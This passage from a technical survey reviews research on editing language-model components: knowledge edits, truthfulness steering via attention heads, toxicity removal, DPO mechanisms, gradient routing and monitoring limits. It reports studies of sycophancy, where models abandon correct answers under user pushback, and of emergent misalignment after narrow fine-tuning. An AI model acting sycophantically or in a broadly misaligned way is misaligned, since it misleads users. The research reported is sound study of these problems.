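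The usual evaluation helps the model in two ways. At each step, it feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer, even if the model would have written something else (teacher forcing). It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed such advantages one by one with Llama 3 8B on 3,000 questions. Each row below adds one change to the row above, and the scores are percentages.

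| Evaluation | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| The model writes until it produces a stop token | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The last change did the most damage. For example, an edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. Similar problems appeared after a single ROME edit to one layer, so neither spreading an edit over several layers nor interference from many edits can explain them. A more likely cause is that the search for the new value rewards only the tokens of the answer, not the text that follows.

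Accumulated edits made the results far worse. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME and MEMIT both scored 0.2% or less in all three models tested. They scored no more than about 11% even under the usual evaluation, so the collapse did not depend on the stricter test. ROME failed even though the researchers used a corrected version, which fixed the inconsistent way the original code computed its keys. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but it still scored below 30%.

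AlphaEdit was not among the six methods. In Suresh and Hariharan's tests, models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, although their success rates matched those in the original paper. The researchers could not tell whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

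## Making a model more truthful through a few attention heads

Unlike a fact, a general tendency such as repeating popular misconceptions has no subject whose name can trigger an edit, so researchers often add the same vector at every token. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) did this at a few attention heads. The model became much more truthful, which seemed to show that those heads encode truthfulness.

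### Adding a direction to chosen heads

The method, ITI for short, needs questions with both truthful and false answers. The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Their best-known result is for Alpaca-7B, an early open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head outputs 128 numbers, which a matrix then maps into the residual stream. ITI has four steps:

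1. Run the model on questions followed by truthful or false answers, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a probe to tell from that output whether the answer was truthful.
3. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each chosen head, find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on truthful ones. Add a multiple of this direction to the head's output whenever the model generates a token.

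If *x* is the residual stream after a layer's attention heads have written to it, the edited stream is

*x*′ = *x* + α · (sum over chosen heads *h* of σₕ *W*ₕ **d**ₕ)

Here **d**ₕ is the head's direction, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, *W*ₕ is the matrix that maps the output into the residual stream, and α sets the strength of the edit. The added vector is the same for every input, so a developer can make the edit permanent by storing the vector in the layer as a constant.

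The original study edited 48 heads and raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score is truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model cannot do well just by declining to answer.

### Random heads with better edits

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the experiment on Alpaca-7B with the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. They compared these with 16 random sets of 16 heads, using the same editing method and a range of strengths. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

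But this comparison favors the chosen heads, because ITI uses the same recorded outputs to choose the heads and to calculate their directions. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its direction is probably noisy too. A random head might therefore fail because its direction is bad, even if a better direction would have worked.

To test this, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each location. They trained on 6,560 pairs of truthful and false answers to the same question. Let *g* be the increase in the log-probability of the truthful answer minus the increase for the false one. Training minimized the average of

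(*g* − 1/(2τ))²

With τ = 0.1, the goal is *g* = 5, which makes the truthful answer about 150 times as probable relative to the false one as it was before. Going beyond the goal also raises the loss, which discourages larger changes than necessary. The edit itself had the form

*x*′ = *x* + (**a** · **o**) · (sum over chosen heads *h* of *W*ₕ **b**ₕ)

where **o** contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer. Training finds the vectors **b**ₕ, which replace ITI's directions, and the vector **a**, which adapts the strength to the input.

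Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as training the same kind of edit on all heads at once, and far better than ITI. But the random sets often did just as well, including sets that had failed with the original recipe, so the chosen heads' success is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each worked as well as the full edit, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 200 of Alpaca's heads would work on their own. The other 19 heads did less well, so the choice of head still mattered in single-head edits.

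The edits were also less confined than "16 random heads" suggests, because they wrote only to those heads but their strength, **a** · **o**, could depend on every head in the same layer. Sixteen random heads fall in about 13 layers on average, so the edits could draw on the outputs of roughly 400 heads. Some of those heads may have carried the information about truthfulness that the edited heads lacked.

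### Does the result hold for simpler edits and newer models?

An earlier study avoids this problem because its edits did not depend on the model's activations. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained a constant vector for each selected head. To select heads, they first trained scaling factors for every head and kept the heads with the largest factors. They also tried ITI's heads and random ones. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions for which the model gave the best answer a higher probability than any false one. The trained vectors modified 3% of each model's heads.

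| Model | Unedited | Original ITI | Trained, random heads | Trained, ITI's heads | Trained, LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

With trained vectors, random heads achieved between 61% and 91% of the gain from LoFiT's heads and did far better than ITI's own heads did with the original recipe. The method of finding the vector therefore mattered more than the choice of heads, though the choice still had some effect, especially in Llama 2 7B. Wang and Veitch found that the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions but had none when the model wrote its own answers. They suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows" but not for what it generates, and they caution that their evidence is not rigorous.

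The original ITI method can harm newer models. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, found that it lowered the same multiple-choice score from 40.2% to 24.5% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations. Their own method replaces ITI's linear probe with a small nonlinear network for each head, and pushes harder on heads that better separate true from false answers. It raised the scores to 44.4% and 42.1%. The paper's largest reported improvement, 81.5%, is relative to Qwen's score after ITI, and the improvement over the unedited model is about 10%.

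Choosing different heads turned a harmful edit into a helpful one, but this is limited evidence for localization. In three Llama models, Zhan and colleagues' method improved on ITI by 4 to 7 percentage points when both used simple average directions, but when they combined their choice of heads with LoFiT's trained vectors, it improved on LoFiT by only about 1.4 points. This fits Wang and Veitch's explanation that the choice of heads matters less once training has found good vectors. No one has fully repeated the Alpaca experiment, with optimized edits at random heads and free-form answers, on any of the newer models.

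### Why so many locations work

Later layers receive only the total in the residual stream. If a certain change to that total makes truthful answers more likely, any head can supply it, even one that previously had nothing to do with truthfulness. This makes editing easy, but it also means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the behavior originates where the edit was made.

But a single head can't make every change, because a head in Alpaca can write in only 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If the edit needs to move the stream in one particular direction and the head's 128 dimensions are random, the closest vector the head can write has a cosine similarity of about √(128/4,096) ≈ 0.18 with that direction. To move the stream one unit in that direction, the head has to write a vector about 5.7 units long, most of which points elsewhere. Sixteen such heads in one layer could together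 write in half of the dimensions, so their combined vector would need to be only about 1.4 units long. In practice, many different changes may improve the answers, and training can look for one that suits the available heads.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of edits at different layers. They trained steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B at mathematics. Most layers gave an improvement, and many gave similar ones. In the Qwen model, vectors added at any two layers before the last shifted the final state in similar directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. But when the shift from an early layer reached a later one, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so the vectors did not all work in the same way.

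The vector at the last layer instead mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt, the unedited model gained 10 to 11 percentage points in mathematics, about three-quarters of the improvement from the vector.

### Where a behavior arises and where one can change it

As with facts, where a model produces a behavior is a separate question from where an editor can change it. *Steer2Edit* (2026) starts from the view that a small subset of components governs many behaviors, but a successful edit shows only that editing the chosen components can change the behavior. As Hase and colleagues pointed out, it does not show that editing them was necessary or the best option. To find where the model produces the behavior, one has to remove something from the unedited model and see whether the behavior changes.

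In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) asked both questions about the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They made 12 rankings of the model's heads, each based on how much a head attended to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 heads from each.

In the first test, they showed the model four photographs and forced the chosen heads to attend to only one. They measured how much more probable the right answer became when the heads attended to the right photograph instead of a wrong one. None of the 12 sets of heads increased this probability significantly more than random heads from the same layers. In the second test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. For two of the sets, this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, while blocking random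 heads had almost no effect. The model therefore relied on the heads in these two sets, but redirecting their attention did not steer it significantly better than redirecting the attention of random heads.

Kadir and Sonntag's results cast doubt on a claim in *Gaze Heads* (2026), which reported that redirecting 100 heads made a model describe a chosen comic panel 83.1% of the time, whereas using random heads failed to redirect it. They note that this comparison used only one random set. In their own steering test, where a score of 1 would mean complete control of the answer, single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84. However, they used a different task, so the original claim may still hold for comics.

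Steering random heads also does not always work. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) selected between 1 and 12 heads in each of three vision-language models, based on their causal effect on judgments about direction. Steering random heads instead did not reproduce the gains. But the study calculated the vectors with a fixed recipe, as ITI does, so searching for better vectors at the random heads might have given a different result.

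### Which location a reliable edit needs

As with facts, finding the source of a behavior should matter mainly to an editor who wants to remove that behavior permanently, since edits in many other places can also change the model's answers.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested this in models where they knew which weights stored the information. They trained two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, to memorize the personal details of groups of invented people, and let training on each group change only certain weights. They then tried several methods of making the models forget some of those people.

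The best ordinary method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses in the smaller model almost as well as a method that was given the weights to change, but it barely targeted those weights. Given one weight that stored the details and one that did not, the size or direction of SimNPO's changes would identify the one that stored them only 51.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the informed method. The researchers then retrained the edited models on other people's details and prompted them for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times per person. Models edited with the informed method revealed the fewest addresses. Those edited with AlphaEdit, which had also been the least successful at making the model forget, revealed many.

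This supports finding the source, with some limits. SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licenses. The informed method also used a different training objective, so its choice of weights may not explain all of its advantage. Most importantly, the researchers had put the information in known places, and it may be more spread out in an ordinary model.

The evidence in ordinary models is mixed. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, dispute the assumption that locating the relevant parameters leads to effective removal. But Guo and colleagues got more durable results by editing the layers that look up a fact, and *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations*, an earlier version of their work, also reports fewer side effects. Existing methods may be poor at finding the source of the information, or there may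 be no compact source.

Monitoring also depends on where a behavior arises. Wang and Veitch point out that one cannot check a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads if changing unrelated heads can alter its answers.

### Side effects

Wang and Veitch measured whether the edited model's answers stayed informative and, for ITI, how much its predictions differed from the original model's. They did not test other abilities, later training or repeated edits, so the random and chosen heads might have differed in how much else they changed, even though they were equally good at making Alpaca truthful.

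Yin and colleagues tested other abilities in Llama 2 7B Chat. After ITI, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and from 40.3% to 37.3% on the MMLU exam. With LoFiT's trained vectors, which improved truthfulness much more than ITI, the scores were 76.7% and 40.5%, so the larger gain did not require a loss of general knowledge. They did not report the same test for vectors trained at random heads.

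The calculation with 128 dimensions suggests that unsuitable heads would cause more side effects, because they would have to write longer vectors. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, heads chosen for their causal role affected general question answering more than random heads did at the same steering strength. But the random heads barely improved the target behavior, so the comparison does not show which heads would do less damage for the same improvement.

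## Reducing unwanted behaviors with component-level edits

Stronger edits usually do more damage, so a fair comparison of side effects has to hold something constant. *Steer2Edit* holds task performance constant when comparing ways of changing broad behaviors. Its own method turns a steering vector into permanent changes to selected heads and neurons.

### From a steering vector to weight edits

In every layer, the method computes one steering vector **v** for the attention heads and another for the MLP. Each vector is the component's average output over responses that show the desired behavior, minus its average output over responses that do not. To make a model refuse harmful requests, the researchers contrasted refusals with helpful replies to ordinary requests. To shorten reasoning, they contrasted the shortest 5% of a model's solutions with the longest 5%.

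Let *W* be the matrix through which a head or neuron writes to the stream, and **μ** its average input. The component's score is

*g* = cos(**v**, *W* **μ**)

A score of 1 means that the component's average output points exactly along the steering vector, and −1 means that it points the opposite way. The edit adds this matrix to *W*:

Δ*W* = λ **v̂** (*W*ᵀ**v̂**)ᵀ / |*W*ᵀ**v̂**|

Here **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1. The change has rank one, like a ROME edit, but its effect is simpler. For every input, it multiplies the component's output along **v̂** by

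1 + λ / |*W*ᵀ**v̂**|

and leaves the rest of the output alone. It therefore reweights something the component already writes, much as ResiDual does in image models, but later layers see the change.

The strength λ depends on the score:

λ = sign(*g*) · max(|*g*| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

A larger ρ makes the edits smaller and rarer, and α controls how many components stay unedited. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold ρα is 0.16, so a head with a score of 0.10 gets no edit. A head with a score of 0.20 gets λ = 1, and one with −0.26 gets λ = −2.5. If |*W*ᵀ**v̂**| is 5 for both edited heads, the head with λ = 1 writes 20% more along the steering vector and the head with λ = −2.5 writes half as much.

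The score does not depend on how strongly a component writes. When the researchers used the raw size of its contribution along **v** instead, the layers with the largest outputs dominated the edit, and the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell to about 0.1%. The score also comes from the intact model, so it does not account for how later components will respond. The formula divides an edit among components but does not predict the edit's effect on behavior. The researchers chose ρ and α by trying a grid of values, discarding those that broke the model on 20 simple prompts, and testing the rest on validation data.

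### Gains at equal performance, and what they cost

At matched task performance, the method beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% in safety and 9.8% in truthfulness, and its reasoning was 12.2% shorter. Safety here is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses under two kinds of jailbreak attack. Both the method and steering lowered task performance, however, so the comparison with unedited models looks less favorable. In this table, task accuracy is the average over mathematics, programming and commonsense questions, and all figures are percentages.

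| Model | Target | Target before | Target after | Tasks before | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusals under attack | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Refusals under attack | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Refusals under attack | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Preference for true answers | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost almost a third of its task accuracy, while Qwen lost almost none. In Llama 3, the loss depended on which judge model labeled the examples. With labels from a different judge model, truthfulness rose to 50.6% and task accuracy did not fall.

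The edited Llama 2 7B also refused more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 60.1% to 66.4% on about 1,000 safe prompts that resemble risky ones. Steering that produced a similar refusal rate on these prompts (65.8%) blocked only 60.5% of the attacks, so the weight edit was much better targeted.

For reasoning, the edit shortened Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average solution on a set of competition mathematics problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. However, it seems to reduce accuracy on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the edited model scored 44.4%, compared with 67.5% under a variant of the edit that produced much longer reasoning.

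The edits for safety were concentrated in a few attention heads, mostly in later layers, and those for truthfulness also used few heads, whereas shortening reasoning required changes to many MLP neurons throughout the network. The researchers conclude that the method reveals real differences in how models produce these behaviors. The safety results support this, since editing only heads produced nearly all of the gain and editing only neurons produced much less.

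But a threshold produces sparse edits by design, and the researchers did not apply the same edits to random components. They tested a version without the threshold, which edits every component. This version ruined Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which supports their view. In Gemma 2 2B, however, it scored slightly higher than the sparse edit on truthfulness (58.0% against 57.0%) and tasks (45.1% against 44.4%).

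### Deleting toxic components

Several groups have tried to reduce toxicity (insults, slurs and similar language) by deletion. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) removed connections between components instead of whole components. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could subtract a head's output from the input to one later component and leave it in the input to all the others. They learned which connections to cut by training a mask with a penalty for each cut. In GPT-2, cutting 12 of about 11,600 connections reduced toxic text with very little loss of performance on other inputs. These cuts have to be made while the model runs, because changing the head's weights would change its output for every later component that reads it.

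*Head Pursuit* (2025) used a cruder edit in Mistral, reversing the sign of the outputs of 8, 16 or 32 heads associated with toxic words. This noticeably reduced toxic replies on two sets of prompts. Reversing random heads left toxicity the same or increased it, so the choice of heads matters when the edit is fixed. The choice may matter less when the edit is learned through training, as it was in the truthfulness edits to random heads.

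Permanent pruning has been less stable. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) reports that removing 0.5% of the attention neurons in OPT-1.3B lowered the share of toxic comments, which stayed low with further pruning. The average toxicity score also fell at first, but could rise again with much more pruning. Pruning MLP neurons was riskier. Two rounds that each removed 0.5% of them, along with some attention neurons, could leave a model completely unable to answer exam questions or predict ordinary text. A possible cause, according to the paper, is that pruning had removed neurons with very large activations, which affect the normalization of everything else.

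### What preference training changes

Developers more often reduce toxicity by training on preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one more probable relative to the other while discouraging large departures from the original model. This training might work by weakening the components that produce insults.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, checked this in GPT-2 Medium. They trained a probe to recognize toxic text from the last layer's state, then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted curse words or insults. The table shows automated toxicity scores on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic replies, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in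 both columns.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| One toxic neuron's vector subtracted from the stream | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Probe direction subtracted from the stream | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| After DPO, with seven toxic neurons made more sensitive | 0.458 | 23.3 |

DPO left the toxic neurons' weights almost unchanged. It made tiny changes to neurons throughout the earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic neurons' input weights less well. This made the toxic neurons less active. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the model became as toxic as before DPO.

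Reduced activity in toxic neurons accounted for a small part of DPO's effect on toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used four models from before DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

The rest came from changes across all the MLP layers. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction while the others wrote more, and the net effect was lower toxicity. Copying only the helpful changes into the original Mistral lowered its toxicity score to 0.138, compared with 0.191 after DPO.

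Yang and colleagues then imitated this pattern without any training. They edited 55% of all MLP neurons, raising a neuron's activation by 1% if its output vector pointed away from toxicity and lowering it by 1% if the vector pointed toward toxicity. In Llama 3.1, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO. The edit harmed ordinary text slightly more than DPO did. A score for overlap with real Wikipedia passages fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the edit and to 0.221 after DPO.

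In these experiments, DPO offset toxicity with many small additions and left the toxic neurons in place. The 2.5% to 24% figures do not measure how much toxicity would remain after deleting those neurons, because the experiment set the neurons to their post-DPO levels, not to zero. But someone looking for edits to make will not find a short list of components to remove among the changes DPO made.

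*CausalDetox* (2026) proposes to create such a list. It fine-tunes selected heads so that their outputs become both necessary and sufficient for predicting toxicity, with a penalty to preserve fluency. Concentrating toxicity in a few heads should make it easier to remove, but would not by itself stop those heads from producing it. Gradient routing applies a related idea during the original training.

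### Tuning only the heads behind sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one form of it, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the user agreed with the answer, and measured how much this lowered the score of an apology relative to a confident reply. About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. In Llama 2 13B Chat, replacing these heads' outputs with averages, one after another, lowered the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

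They then fine-tuned only the 64 most influential of the 1,600 heads, training the model to keep correct answers and revise wrong ones. The table compares the results with those of other training approaches, in percent.

| Llama 2 13B Chat | Does not apologize | Keeps a correct answer | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.1 | 18.9 | 33.9 |
| All weights trained | 61.6 | 84.1 | 25.3 |
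| 64 chosen heads trained | 71.9 | 86.7 | 35.5 |
| 64 random heads trained | 60.1 | 74.1 | Not reported |
| LoRA | 70.0 | 79.7 | 37.9 |

Tuning the chosen heads worked best against sycophancy and did not harm mathematics. The difference between tuning heads and training all the weights was even larger in Mistral 7B, where accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 65.8% to 8.2% after training all the weights but was 66.7% after tuning 32 heads. Programming scores fell slightly in Llama 2 13B, from 23.2% to 20.7%.

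The random heads weaken the case for precise localization. They achieved more than 80% of the improvement on both measures of sycophancy, though with more variation between runs. LoRA, which adds a small low-rank change to weight matrices across the network, was nearly as good at preventing apologies and slightly better at mathematics. Much of the protection against side effects may therefore come from limiting the size of the change, wherever it is made.

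The edit also barely affected another form of sycophancy, in which models choose answers that match the user's stated views on philosophy, politics and language research. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the rate fell only from 83.5% to 81.3% with the edit, and to 80.7% when all the weights were trained. The model had mostly learned how to respond to a particular kind of challenge, since the edit's two-point drop is tiny compared with the 68-point gain in keeping correct answers. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the drop as generalization.

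Later work partly supports these findings. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that steering to reduce the same switch from correct to incorrect answers worked best in a small set of middle-layer heads. These heads, like those Chen and colleagues found, attended unusually strongly to the user's expressions of doubt. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also worked on other factual questions, but those questions don't test agreement with opinions.

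### Repairing a model with 17 heads

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, a researcher tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. They ran the fine-tuned model and the original on the same prompt, and copied the outputs of selected components from the original into the fine-tuned model.

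The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of MLP neurons. It added components one at a time, keeping those that improved multiple-choice medical answers without lowering a science score too far. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19. Another language model then judged written answers to 36 new medical questions, and was not told which version of the model had written them.

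| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The repair's effect depended on the choice of components. On the multiple-choice test, editing the 17 heads raised the margin in favor of safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for editing 17 random components. But editing the 17 heads also raised the margin on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random components, so some of the effect was not specific to medicine. The judge did not evaluate written answers from the version with random components edited. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, but only after the experimenter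 loosened a search setting.

This is still some way from a targeted edit. A head's output in the original model depends on everything the original computed in earlier layers, so copying 17 outputs brings in the results of far more than 17 heads. Copying them also requires running both models, and the experimenter did not build a version that changes only the weights. The experiment used one random seed. The test questions were all medical, so the results don't show whether copying the same heads' outputs would repair the wider misbehavior.

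One of the controls shows that judging an edit by logits can make it seem to have installed a behavior even when most written answers are still safe. Adding the harmful direction to the original model lowered its margin on the multiple-choice test from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9. With the harmful direction added, 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 12 for the random direction and 14 for the untouched model.

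The same experimenter also tested for side effects on personality with two-choice questions. Switching off 17 components to jointly reduce sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness raised the share of psychopathic answers from 9% to 35%, which a test of general ability would not have shown.

### Persona and task add up only locally

An instruction such as "As a doctor, review this plan" combines a persona with a task. If the two had separate, additive effects on the stream, an editor could remove the persona by subtracting its part. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and two small Qwen2.5 models. For each combination, Xu ran four prompts, with and without the persona and the task, and predicted the combined state as

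baseline + (persona only − baseline) + (task only − baseline)

Xu then replaced the real state with the predicted sum at a single token and layer, and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the next ten tokens. In Gemma, across 48 combinations of persona and task, replacing the state at the prompt's last token gave a median KL divergence of 0.07 at layer 10, 0.23 at layer 14 and 0.52 at layer 18. The median was even smaller for replacements at the first two tokens of the answer. The sum was therefore a good substitute for the real state around the start of the answer, in the early and middle layers.

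This does not mean that the sum contained the persona. In a second test, Xu counted answers with at least one word typical of the persona, such as "symptoms" for a doctor. Of 24 answers, 16 had such a word with the normal prompt, 14 with the predicted state, and 15 when Xu subtracted the persona's part, but only 1 did when the prompt did not mention the persona. The model could evidently recover the persona by attending to its description earlier in the prompt, which also makes the low KL figures less impressive.

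Xu confirmed this with the reverse test, removing the persona's description and inserting the predicted state at the last token. The median KL divergence from the answers with the full prompt fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even inserting the exact state from the full prompt lowered it only to 2.64, and inserting predicted states at several layers did not help. A single subtraction at the start of an answer is therefore unlikely to remove a behavior that the model can pick up again from the text. Weight edits avoid part of this problem because they act at every token, but Xu did not test them.

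### Edits at several layers interact

Many recent editing methods work with features rather than heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's state as a sum of a few features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so an editor could delete the "insult" features at several layers.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured whether interventions at different layers add up. They replaced the state at selected layers with the autoencoders' reconstructions and recorded the increase in the model's prediction loss. Their measure of interaction, which they call overinteraction, is

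increase from replacing all the layers together − sum of the increases from replacing each alone

If replacing either of two layers alone adds 0.5 to the loss and replacing both adds 0.7, the overinteraction is −0.3, and adding up the separate effects would overstate the damage. In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary autoencoders at four layers gave large negative overinteractions, especially when each reconstruction used few directions. The sum can also understate the damage, as it did with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 Small.

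One cause is that each layer's state mostly repeats what earlier layers wrote, so dictionaries trained separately contain many of the same features. Poduval and colleagues use a linear formula to predict each selected layer's state from the previous one, and train the autoencoder only on what the formula misses. In Pythia, this brought overinteraction much closer to zero when reconstructions used at least 80 directions. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers together raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, while ordinary autoencoders raised it by 1.59 to 2.37.

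More predictable replacement did not always improve edits. In one test, researchers deleted features in Pythia to remove a misleading cue while keeping useful information. The new autoencoders usually did worse, most clearly when the deletions covered all four layers. Because a feature now describes only what is new at its layer, deleting it may also remove something that later layers need.

### Which tests of reliability are missing

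The next table applies the five requirements for a reliable edit to the three most complete attempts.

| Requirement | *Steer2Edit* | Tuning 64 heads against sycophancy | Copying 17 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the target behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works on other prompts | Yes, on two attacks and a second truthfulness test | On factual questions, barely on opinions | On new medical questions |
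| Leaves other behavior alone | Varies greatly by model | Mostly | Science accuracy unchanged, little else tested |
| Survives later edits and training | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Has an effect predictable in advance | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The lack of tests of whether edits survive later training matters most for edits that offset a behavior. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 remained after DPO, and making seven of them more sensitive brought the toxicity back. That was a deliberate change to the weights, so it does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect.

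Testing whether an edit's effects are predictable would be easier. Steer2Edit's formula gives the exact change in each component's output for a given input, and the best settings for the 70-billion-parameter Llama were close to those for the smaller one. Researchers could measure refusal rates and task accuracy at a few settings, then predict both for new settings or a larger model before making the edit.

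## Training a model so that a behavior can be removed

Most of the edits so far were made to finished models trained only to predict accurately. Training the components together in this way does not push them toward separate functions, so several groups have changed the training.

### Choosing where a model learns something

In ordinary training, every example can change weights throughout the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let some examples change only a chosen region. The model computes its output as usual, but a mask blocks or weakens the gradients that would change other weights. To remove a topic, they use three steps:

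1. Expand: add new neurons to a few layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch. On text about the unwanted topic, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune on other text to repair the damage.

The first test of routing used a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The unwanted topic was forests, and a fifth of the stories mentioned trees or woodland. The researchers compared routing with filtering, which means training a new model without the labeled stories. When they labeled only some of the forest stories, routing removed more of the topic than filtering did. When they labeled all of them, filtering was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories,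 in proportion to how much text they routed.

In a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. After deleting the neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text. They then tried to bring the topic back by training on two biology examples. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose above its original level.

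| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology texts on hazardous topics | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| The same texts, ignoring the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary educational web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The second row shows that the effect reached well beyond the 20 tokens. But the deletion alone harmed ordinary text more than biology, so it was not a targeted edit. Biology was harmed more only after the repair, which favored ordinary text because it used ordinary text.

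Another experiment applied routing directly to the residual stream. While training a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers restricted gradients from the token "California" to one of the stream's dimensions in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens whose unembedding vectors aligned most closely with that dimension were forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado and Texas, though the researchers had routed only "California". Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California.

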